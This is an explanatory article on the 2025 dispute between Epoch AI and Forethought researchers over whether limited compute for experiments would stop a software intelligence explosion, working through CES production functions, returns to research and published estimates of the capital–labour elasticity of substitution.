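# The 2025 dispute over whether compute bottlenecks block a software intelligence explosion

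## The feedback loop and the experiments it depends on

A software intelligence explosion, sometimes called a "software-only singularity", is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software, each improvement helps produce the next, and no hardware is added. "Software" here means everything that makes AI better other than added computing power, which includes algorithms, training data, training methods and ways of running a finished model. A company can use better software almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction, so a feedback loop that needs only better software could run much faster than one that also needs new chips.

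In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether such a loop could keep going. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expected a shortage of computing power ("compute") to stop it early. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, thought the loop had a fair chance of going a long way before that happened. They disagreed because they had different views about what AI researchers need compute for.

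### How AI research uses compute

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by passing huge quantities of text and other data through the model. Much of AI research is about getting a better model from the same amount of training, so progress can be measured by the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method halves that compute, software efficiency has doubled.

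Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if she removed low-quality web pages from its training data. She writes a filter, trains one small model with it and one without, and compares the two. If the filter helps, she repeats the test with larger models, because a gain at one size may vanish at another. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted in a 2026 Epoch AI post on software progress). The company combines the ideas that survive in one large final training run, which produces the model it releases. This process also involves a lot of less glamorous work, which Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list. It has six categories and more than sixty tasks, including watching training runs for faults and keeping clusters of chips working.

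*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that final runs took only 9.6% of it. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments of many sizes, artificial training data, and models that were never released. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the calculations performed than of the money spent.

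So a company's chips do three different jobs:

- Research compute runs experiments. It is the K in the equations below.
- Training compute goes into the final runs that produce released models.
- Inference compute runs models that already exist. Some of it answers customers' questions, and some of it can run AI systems that do the company's own research.

Companies do not divide their accounts this way. According to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, OpenAI's 2024 compute spending included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion, spread over several years, for research. If Denain and Wu are right that final runs cost only about $500 million, most of the "training" spending went to experiments. Anyone measuring K from outside the companies has to interpret labels like these. OpenAI has since committed to roughly $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, about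 three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### From better software to more researchers

Cognitive labour, written L, is the thinking that goes into research, whether a person or an AI system does it. While only people can do this work, a company gets more of it by hiring. Once AI systems can do it too, the company can also run more copies of a model, and the number of copies depends on how much inference compute each one needs.

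That number could be very large, because training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model of the day could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, put the potential workforce of a single leading developer at the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. Their estimate assumes that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

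The loop starts when AI workers find a better method that lets the same chips run more copies of the model, or lets the company run a more capable model using the same amount of compute. Either way, the company has more cognitive labour, which it uses to find the next method sooner.

Eth and Davidson noted that the first systems able to replace researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until further efficiency gains reduced the computation needed.

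Parts of this loop already exist. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI systems wrote only a few percent of the code it approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed on their own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates, using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. It puts the gain since coding agents arrived at around 9% per point, though this seemed to be climbing.

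### When the loop accelerates

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that this does not follow, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on whether a larger workforce speeds research up more than harder problems slow it down.

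Economists have a standard way to set the two against each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for an AI company as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where

- A is the quality of the company's software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves;
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research;
- φ (phi) captures how past progress affects further progress: when φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the one before;
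- F(K, L) is total research effort, some combination of research compute and cognitive labour;
- λ (lambda), at most 1, is a penalty for working in parallel: twice the effort at one time yields less than twice the progress if people duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

The equation descends from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. Economists have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give it with a single research input and sum up its behaviour in one number, the returns to research effort:

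r = λ / (1 − φ)

In plain terms, r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (The formula and the plain reading agree exactly when research input grows at a steady rate.)

If labour is the only input and AI systems do all the work, then F equals L, the number of AI workers. That number is A times the available inference compute, divided by the compute that one worker needed at the outset, so L rises in proportion to A when the chips are fixed. Substituting this into the equation makes dA/dt proportional to A^(φ+λ), and dividing by A shows that the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). This rate rises as software improves if φ + λ is above 1, which for φ below 1 is the same as r above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, contains the same derivation for a fixed stock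 of compute.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example. It starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers' worth of ideas. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. They compare a case where each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last with one where it needs one and a half times as many. The table extends their figures to a fourth doubling in both cases.

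| Researchers at work | Papers needed, tripling | Months taken | Papers needed, rising by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. In that case r is about 0.63 and progress slows down. If the number rises by only half, r is about 1.7 and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Taken literally, this implies infinitely many doublings within eight months. That result is an artifact of the toy model, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much and r must eventually fall. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, r would be 1 and every doubling would take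 two months.

Software progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles out. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months before progress slows substantially. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### What Eth and Davidson concluded

In a report published on 26 March 2025, Eth and Davidson tried to estimate whether r for AI research is above or below 1. They compared past gains in software efficiency with past growth in research effort, mostly approximated by the number of researchers. For image recognition, the field they thought most relevant among those with a usable estimate, they used Epoch AI's median r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning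 (training by trial and reward), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then adjusted upwards because these figures omit improvements made after the main training run and count only reductions in the compute needed for existing abilities, not the gain of new ones. Their best guess after the adjustment was between 1 and 4.

They acknowledged that compute was growing throughout the period behind these estimates, so some of the progress that seems to come from more researchers may have come from more chips to experiment on. Adjusting for fixed hardware, they cut the range to roughly 0.5 to 2, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. They also considered the months it takes to train each new model, and expected this to delay an explosion more than prevent one. They concluded that an explosion on fixed hardware is "at least decently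 likely", but weren't confident either way. The Google DeepMind paper, which relied on the 2024 survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, similarly concluded that the evidence was inconclusive but that returns high enough for runaway growth remained plausible.

The cut from "1 to 4" down to "0.5 to 2" was a judgement, not a measurement. A great deal hangs on it.

### Why experiments might break the loop

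The compute objection is that researchers can't tell whether a new training method works until they train a model with it, and that takes chips. If a company gained a million brilliant AI researchers but no new chips, they would soon be queuing for the same machines. They could plan their tests better and waste fewer of them, but once they had eliminated the waste, the supply of chips would limit how fast they progressed.

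The pace would then drop, because ideas get harder to find. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they have already made some of the easy ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples: deleting duplicated text from web data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. If each later discovery takes more tests and the number of tests stays fixed, progress slows however many researchers there are.

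In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers said that finding better algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of compute. The interviewers concluded that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but that abundant AI labour could probably get significantly more out of the same compute.

The objection concerns the F(K, L) term in the equation, because the calculation with r treated labour as the only input. If K is fixed while L grows without limit, the outcome depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. An r above 1 still means acceleration if thinking replaces them easily. If it replaces them poorly, research effort stops rising no matter how many AI workers the company runs, so an r of 1.4 estimated while compute was growing does not guarantee acceleration. Both sides in 2025 argued over this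 using the CES function, a formula from economics that describes how far one input can replace another.

The exchange consists mainly of four pieces, all from 2025:

- Shortly before 4 April: Erdil and Barnett raise the objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.
- 4 April, updated 18 May: Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).
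- July, with a version dated 16 August: Whitfill and Wu release their paper, which tests the question on data from four AI companies.
- 2025: Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, review the evidence on r for Epoch AI.

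## How complementary inputs put a ceiling on research speed

Erdil and Barnett made their case in a few paragraphs of a longer post for Epoch AI, most of which argues that AI will create more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research. Set out as premises, the case is:

1. AI research needs both thinking and data from experiments.
2. Thinking and experiments are complements, so a lot more of one achieves little without more of the other.
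3. Experiments run on compute, and a purely software-driven acceleration adds none.
4. Nobody has a good estimate of how well thinking can replace experiments in AI research. Elsewhere in the economy inputs often replace each other poorly. In American manufacturing, for example, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7.
5. An elasticity of 0.7 is low enough to end the acceleration before software efficiency has improved tenfold.

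Erdil and Barnett conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "an unlikely outcome rather than a likely one". They don't rule it out, because they consider their evidence poor and AI research might have an elasticity of 1 or more.

Their evidence that experiments matter comes from comparing fields of software. AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at three to four times a year. They acknowledge that this comparison can't show how far thinking could replace experiments. They also point out that programming libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated much research work without causing an explosion of discoveries. That suggests the remaining tasks hold research back, but it doesn't specifically address the tradeoff between thinking and experiments. Neither observation provides a number for AI research,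 so the argument rests heavily on the 0.7 taken from factories.

### The CES function

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose chips become 10% more expensive relative to researchers. With σ at 0.7, a cost-minimising company cuts its ratio of chips to researchers by about 7%. The cut is smaller than the price rise, so chips take up a larger share of the budget. With σ above 1, the company would cut the ratio by more than 10% and chips' share would fall.

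Economists usually build this property into a production formula called the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". "Constant" means that σ has the same value whether a company has ten chips per researcher or ten million. Applied to the research effort F in the previous section's equation, it is

F(K, L) = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where

- research compute K and cognitive labour L are multiples of today's amounts, so that K, L and F all equal 1 today;
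- ρ (rho) is σ on another scale, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative for complements and positive for substitutes;
- a is the compute weight. At the starting point, one percent more compute raises research effort by a percent, and one percent more labour raises it by 1 − a percent.

For σ = 0.7, the conversion gives ρ = −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43. Davidson rounded this to −0.4, which corresponds to a σ of 0.71. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula would divide by zero, but its limit as ρ approaches zero is the simpler Cobb–Douglas function, K^a · L^(1 − a). In that case, more labour always increases output, but at a diminishing rate.

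### Where the ceiling comes from

Now hold compute at today's level, so K = 1, and let labour grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ gets smaller as L gets larger. At ρ = −0.4, for instance, a hundred times as much labour makes L^ρ equal to 0.16, and a hundred thousand times as much makes it 0.01. The labour term inside the brackets shrinks towards zero and leaves only the compute term, a. Research effort therefore approaches

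ceiling = a^(1/ρ)

The ceiling is the highest research speed a company could reach with unlimited labour and fixed compute, as a multiple of today's speed. If a = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 for ρ = −1, about 5.7 for −0.4, 32 for −0.2 and 1,024 for −0.1. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. In Davidson's illustration, a company that put an unlimited number of superintelligent AI researchers to work today would progress only about thirty times faster if ρ were −0.2.

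The table gives research speed at intermediate amounts of labour, with a at 0.5 and no added compute.

| Cognitive labour, compared with today | Speed at ρ = −0.4 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

(These figures treat research effort as the speed of progress, as Davidson does. A penalty for working in parallel, λ below 1, would lower all of them.)

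The choice between these values of ρ matters little with ten times the labour but enormously with a hundred thousand times. Davidson argued from this pattern that if ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, compute shortages would matter little while labour grew by one to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and a lot from about five onwards. His claim is reasonable for the first two orders of magnitude but optimistic for the third, because the speeds are already 10 and 32 with a thousand times the labour.

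### The compute weight

Davidson set a at 0.5 throughout and described it as less important than ρ. The height of the ceiling depends heavily on both.

| ρ | Ceiling if a = 1/3 | Ceiling if a = 1/2 | Ceiling if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 15.6 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 243 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 58 |

At ρ = −0.2, raising the compute weight a from one third to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 243 to 7.6. With a held at 0.5, ρ would have to fall from about −0.13 to −0.34 to produce the same drop.

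In principle, a company's compute weight can be calculated from its accounts. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimises its costs, and doubling every input doubles research effort, the share of the research budget spent on an input equals the percentage gain in research effort from one percent more of that input. So if half the budget is spent on compute, *a* is 0.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites American figures in which labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development, which would put *a* near one third. But those figures cover all kinds of research, much of which uses far less compute than AI research does. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use data on AI laboratories to put the weight at about two thirds. Their figure is more relevant to an AI company, although it depends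 on how one divides the company's chips between research and other uses.

### Why a limit on speed does not limit progress

Davidson wrote that he was "not sure" where Epoch AI got its claim that the acceleration would fizzle out within an order of magnitude. In his attempted reconstruction, if ρ = −0.4, research could never go more than about six times faster than today, and it would slow as it neared that limit because ideas get harder to find.

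The ceiling limits speed, while Epoch AI's claim is about how much software improves in total. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year. At 5.7 times that pace, software would improve about 500-fold in a year if ideas got no harder to find. A ceiling of 5.7 therefore can't by itself make progress fizzle out before software improves tenfold. The growing difficulty of finding ideas has to account for much of the slowdown.

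The reconstruction that follows is a new calculation, which neither Epoch AI nor Davidson published. When AI systems do all the thinking on fixed chips, a one percent improvement in software yields one percent more cognitive labour. If labour were the only input, research effort would also rise by one percent. With compute as a second input, it rises by only a fraction s of one percent, where

s = (1 − a) · L^ρ / [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]

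This fraction is labour's share of the marginal gain: the part of a one percent gain from expanding both inputs that comes from expanding labour. Putting it into the growth equation changes the condition on r, the returns to software research, from r > 1 to

s · r > 1

Labour's share, s, starts at 1 − a. If ρ is negative, s falls as labour grows, because extra thinking achieves less and less without extra experiments. The acceleration ends when s drops to 1/r.

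With a = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and r = 3, s starts at one half, so s · r is 1.5 and the loop accelerates. It stops accelerating when s reaches one third, which happens when L^ρ has fallen to one half. At that point labour has grown by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, and so has software efficiency, because the two rise together when the chips are fixed. (The ceiling on speed is also about 5.7, but this is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.) With r = 2, s · r starts at exactly 1 and then falls, so the loop never accelerates.

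Epoch AI's claim fits this calculation surprisingly well, since all its central estimates of r give less than an order of magnitude of acceleration. Those estimates ran from 0.8 to 3.5 for different fields of software. At 3.5, the acceleration ends after a 9.9-fold improvement, and at the others, all below 2, it never begins. At r = 4, the top of the range that Eth and Davidson considered before adjusting for fixed hardware, it ends after about a 16-fold improvement. Erdil and Barnett may not have reached Epoch AI's claim this way, however.

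The acceleration is also very weak while it lasts. In the example with r = 3, the percentage growth rate of software peaks at most 15% above its starting value. It then declines slowly, returning to the starting value only after software has improved about 37-fold. Software therefore keeps improving faster than it did at the start well after the acceleration ends, which matters if "fizzle" means a return to ordinary speed.

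A calculation on that reading also gives a result close to Epoch AI's figure. If the company has unlimited labour from the first day, σ is exactly 0.7 and a is 0.5, research runs at its ceiling of 5.0 times today's speed. Because ideas get harder to find, growth falls back to today's rate once software has improved by a factor equal to the ceiling raised to the power r. With r at 1.4, Epoch AI's median for image recognition, that factor is 9.6.

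Both calculations depend on how much labour the company has when the loop begins. The r = 3 example assumes a workforce of today's size, which is reasonable if the first AI researchers need so much computation that a company can run only the equivalent of a few thousand people. If automation instead multiplied cognitive labour a thousandfold at once, then at ρ = −0.4 research would run 4.9 times faster, but labour's share would already have fallen to 6%. Further acceleration would need an r of about 17. Below that, research would slow down from its new, higher speed.

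### What decides whether the acceleration starts

At today's mix of labour and compute, labour's share is 1 − a for any ρ, so whether the loop accelerates at first depends on (1 − a) · r. The elasticity of substitution determines what happens afterwards.

Davidson noted that his earlier report with Eth had assumed ρ = 0, the Cobb–Douglas case, in which labour's share never changes. With a at 0.5, that assumption halves the effective returns to software research. This matches the ranges Eth and Davidson gave, which were 1 to 4 before allowing for fixed hardware and 0.5 to 2 after. Ho and Whitfill made the Cobb–Douglas calculation with a compute weight of about two thirds, which divides effective returns by three, to below 1. On their numbers, progress would slow down from the start even though the model has no ceiling, and a higher σ would support the case for an explosion only if it was well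 above 1.

The r in s · r measures returns to all research effort, so it should not include a discount for fixed compute. Including one would count the same obstacle twice. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 is closer to what the formula needs than their range of 0.5 to 2, though growing compute may have inflated the higher range.

### Conditions for explosive growth

Whitfill and Wu worked out when the percentage growth rate of software would eventually rise without limit, rather than accelerate only temporarily. They assume that AI systems can replace human researchers completely and that the chips stay fixed. Under these assumptions, the outcome depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

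| Elasticity of substitution | Labour's share as AI labour grows | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | falls towards 0 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | stays at 1 − a | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | rises towards 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, research effort can't rise above its ceiling however many AI workers the company runs. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(φ − 1) times a bounded quantity, so the growth rate can rise without limit only if φ, the effect of past progress on further progress, is above 1. In that case, each percentage gain in software would make the next one easier to find, and a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and the long record of ideas getting harder to find supports their view.

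If σ equals 1, research effort is K^a · L^(1 − a). Labour grows in proportion to A, so research effort grows as A^(1 − a), and the speed of improvement is proportional to A^(φ + (1 − a)λ). Growth is explosive when that exponent is above 1. For φ below 1, this is equivalent to (1 − a) · r > 1.

If σ is above 1, AI labour can eventually substitute for experiments. Once AI labour is abundant enough, research effort is roughly proportional to labour alone. The condition for an explosion is then again φ + λ > 1, or r > 1 for φ below 1, as in a model without experiments.

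These conditions describe the equation's long-run behaviour, which can differ from its early behaviour. With a = 0.5, r = 1.4 and σ = 1.25, the inputs are substitutes. Labour's share starts at one half, which is too low for acceleration, and the growth rate falls until software has improved almost a hundredfold. This still counts as an explosion in the model because growth accelerates after that. If σ is instead 0.91, so that ρ is −0.1, and r is 3, no explosion is possible in the long run, but growth accelerates until software has improved 1,024-fold. The long-run result would probably matter little to people living through that acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also separates local acceleration from acceleration that sustains itself in the limit, and reserves "explosion" for the second. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration that later dies out a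 "growth spurt".

The prediction of infinite software quality deserves little weight for another reason. When the exponent on A is above 1, the equation produces hyperbolic growth, in which software quality becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models believes this will happen, but he argues that such a model can still be useful if it fits well over many orders of magnitude before some limit takes over. He also shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time needed for one round of the loop shrinks towards zero, which is an unstated assumption in the economists' equations. Growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity, as when the speed of improvement is proportional to A · log(A).

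### Ceilings that move

The formula a^(1/ρ) gives a fixed ceiling only while a and ρ stay the same. *Efficiency vs Capability* works out a case in which the ceiling moves, although the scarce input there is human labour. AI systems can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 in the paper's main calibration. If AI does half of them, unlimited AI labour could raise research output to about 5.9 times what people would achieve alone. If AI does 90%, the limit is about 370 times. Each newly automated task raises the ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating while people still do some of the work, provided tasks are automated quickly enough.

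Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But their model assumes that a richer economy can pay for more research, so it does not address a company with a fixed number of chips.

Neither result removes the compute objection. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability* explicitly leaves out compute for experiments, and automating another thinking task does not add chips to run experiments on. Research that depended less on experiments would raise the compute ceiling. If new methods cut the compute weight from one half to one tenth, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would rise from 5.7 to 316.

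## Elasticities measured in the wider economy

Erdil and Barnett took their elasticity of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 working paper on American factories, *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. Davidson considered a wider range because he had been told that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to elasticities of 0.45 and 0.87. With a compute weight of one half, these values put the ceiling between 1.8 and 102 times today's speed. Economists' estimates still vary this much after more than sixty years because the elasticity is very hard to measure.

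### Why the elasticity is hard to measure

The inputs in these studies are labour and capital (buildings and equipment). Ideally, an economist would raise wages relative to the cost of machines, hold everything else fixed, and see how far firms shift towards machines. In practice, wages and machinery per worker have risen together for decades while technology has also changed.

Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms end up with 7% more machinery per worker. If technology stayed the same, σ is 0.7. But if better machines came onto the market, and firms would have bought 3% more machinery per worker even at the old prices, then only the other 4% was a response to wages, and σ is 0.4. The national statistics are the same in both cases. Oberfield and Raval cite a 1978 proof by Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez that data over time on output, inputs and the marginal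 product of each input aren't enough on their own to distinguish such cases.

One way around this is to assume something about how technology changed, but the estimate then depends on that assumption. In 1976, Ernst Berndt found an elasticity of about 1 for the United States by assuming that new technology favoured neither input. Later researchers dropped that assumption and got 0.5 to 0.9. The alternative is to find wage differences that technology didn't cause, as Oberfield and Raval tried to do.

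### How Oberfield and Raval measured it

In the version of *Micro Data and Macro Technology* published in *Econometrica*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) used a census of American manufacturing that covers more than 180,000 plants in each round. They assumed capital costs about the same across the country. Wages vary between commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work, so a plant in a high-wage zone has more reason to use machines.

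They compared plants in the same narrow industry and the same year, and measured how the ratio of capital costs to labour costs varied with the local wage. If σ were 1, the ratio would be the same in every zone. If σ were 0.4, a plant facing 10% higher wages would use only about 4% more machinery per worker, so the ratio would be about 6% lower. Wage differences between zones last a long time (the correlation between local wages in 1990 and 2000 was 0.93), so the plants had time to adjust.

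High local wages might instead reflect skilled workers or unusually productive plants, which would push the estimate towards 1. Oberfield and Raval adjusted wages for education and experience. As a further check, they used only the wage differences they could predict from other causes, such as a pleasant climate, which makes people willing to accept lower pay. The main estimates for a single plant ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, and the checks gave 0.3 to 0.6.

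A whole sector can substitute more easily than one plant can. When wages rise, plants that rely on machines gain a cost advantage and take customers from plants that rely on workers. In its simplest form, the sector's elasticity is

σ_sector = (1 − χ) · σ_plant + χ · ε

where

- χ (chi) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labour;
- ε (epsilon) measures how strongly business moves between plants when their costs change.

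In 1987 the average plant elasticity was 0.43, χ averaged about 0.1, and ε, adjusted for the materials plants buy, was about 2.9. For a typical industry, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.68. Including shifts between industries raises the figure to 0.72 for all of manufacturing.

In the 2014 version, the sector's elasticity rose slightly from 0.67 in 1972 to 0.73 in 2007, the source of the "about 0.7" figure. In the 2021 version, it fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007, with an overall range of 0.5 to 0.7. After allowing for plants that open or close in response to wages, Oberfield and Raval put the true value between bounds that average 0.35 and 0.65. These revisions strengthen Erdil and Barnett's argument if factory figures apply to AI research. With a compute weight of one half, an elasticity of 0.54 gives a ceiling of 2.3, compared with 5.0 for an elasticity of 0.7.

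The 2014 paper also estimates elasticities of 0.81 for Chile, 0.84 for Colombia and 1.15 for India. Converted in the same way, the estimates for Chile and Colombia give ceilings of 19 and 38, while India's gives no ceiling. Oberfield and Raval explain that an economy's elasticity is higher when its plants differ more in how much capital they use, so it depends only partly on how easily each plant can substitute capital for labor. An AI company could get a similar effect by moving researchers from projects that need a lot of compute to projects that need little, but data on factories can't show how much it would gain.

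### What happens when economists pool the estimates

Two teams have combined the published estimates statistically. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87. This corresponds to ρ between −1.22 and −0.15. Davidson reported almost exactly the same range without a source, so his figures probably came from this paper.

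*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies covering many countries. It found that publication bias accounted for much of the average estimate, which was 0.9 when each study counted equally, close to the commonly assumed value of 1.

The bias arises because economists can easily recognize a negative elasticity as an error, since it would mean that firms use fewer machines when workers become more expensive. They then try another method or leave the result out. Noisy data also produce estimates that are far too high, but these are harder to spot, so they get published. The average published estimate is therefore too high, even if every researcher acted sensibly.

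Gechert and colleagues corrected for publication bias by comparing precise estimates with imprecise ones. Without the bias, the two groups should have about the same average, but in the published studies the imprecise estimates were higher. The team fitted a line relating each estimate to its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and read off the value at a standard error of zero, which was about 0.5. Four more complicated methods gave values between 0.43 and 0.55, and one of them implied that positive estimates were six times more likely to be published than negative ones.

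They then gave more weight to the studies they considered better designed. They preferred comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and methods that accounted for how firms respond to the cost of capital. This lowered the average to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.6. They acknowledged that the choice of best methods is subjective.

Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the wide variation in estimates to how researchers model technological change, while Gechert and colleagues found that such assumptions made little systematic difference. Both teams reject an elasticity of 1, the value Eth and Davidson assumed in their first report.

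### An estimate from research itself

Neither survey is specifically about research. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated the elasticity between research capital and research labour in the United States from 1968 to 2019. They measured output by new patent applications, labour by hours worked in scientific, technical and health occupations, and capital by total past investment in research and development, less 15% depreciation a year.

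Their two preferred versions gave elasticities of 0.79 and 0.76. When they replaced patent applications with productivity growth or highly cited patents, their preferred estimates ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. This supports Erdil and Barnett, because it suggests that research follows the same pattern as the rest of the economy.

However, the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about technology, which the team had to make because they used national data over time. Other assumptions gave elasticities from 0.74 to 2.5, although they fitted the data less well. The team's measure of capital is also a poor match for laboratory equipment. The American national accounts value research investment largely by what it cost, including researchers' pay, so part of this "capital" is past labour.

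Growiec and colleagues also argue that, contrary to economists' usual view, ideas may not be getting harder to find, and researchers may instead lack the equipment to find them. However, when they measured output by productivity growth, they did find that researchers were becoming less productive. If their main interpretation is right, an estimate of r that counts only researchers will overstate how much harder ideas are getting to find, because part of the effect comes from a shortage of equipment.

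The table converts the main estimates into ceilings, again with a compute weight of one half.

| Estimate | σ | ρ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval, 2014 | 0.7 | −0.43 | 5.0 |
| Oberfield and Raval, 2021 | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 | 2 to 5.0 |
| The same, allowing for plants opening and closing | 0.35 to 0.65 | −1.86 to −0.54 | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| Knoblach and colleagues, and the range Davidson was told | 0.45 to 0.87 | −1.2 to −0.15 | 1.8 to 102 |
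| Gechert and colleagues, average of published estimates | 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| The same, with preferred methods | 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.3 |
| Growiec and colleagues, research only | 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.43 to −0.25 | 5.0 to 16 |

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ when σ is close to 1. Correcting for publication bias lowers σ from 0.9 to 0.5 and the ceiling from 512 to 2. The ceiling also depends on the weight on capital. Growiec and colleagues set this weight at one third in one of their preferred versions, which would give a ceiling of about 67, and estimated it at 0.42 in the other, which would give about 16.

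### From factories to AI research

Davidson gave several reasons to distrust these numbers as a guide to AI research, the first being that they are noisy and hard to estimate. The two surveys confirm that the estimates are noisy, which is a reason to be less confident in 0.7 but not to expect a higher number. The errors that Gechert and colleagues identified mostly made the elasticity look too high, and correcting them lowers the ceiling.

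Davidson's objection about extrapolation is much stronger. He called it "truly heroic" to extrapolate from these estimates to a software intelligence explosion. He pointed out that the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only about a factor of two in the underlying data, while the ratio of cognitive labour to compute would change by several orders of magnitude in a software intelligence explosion.

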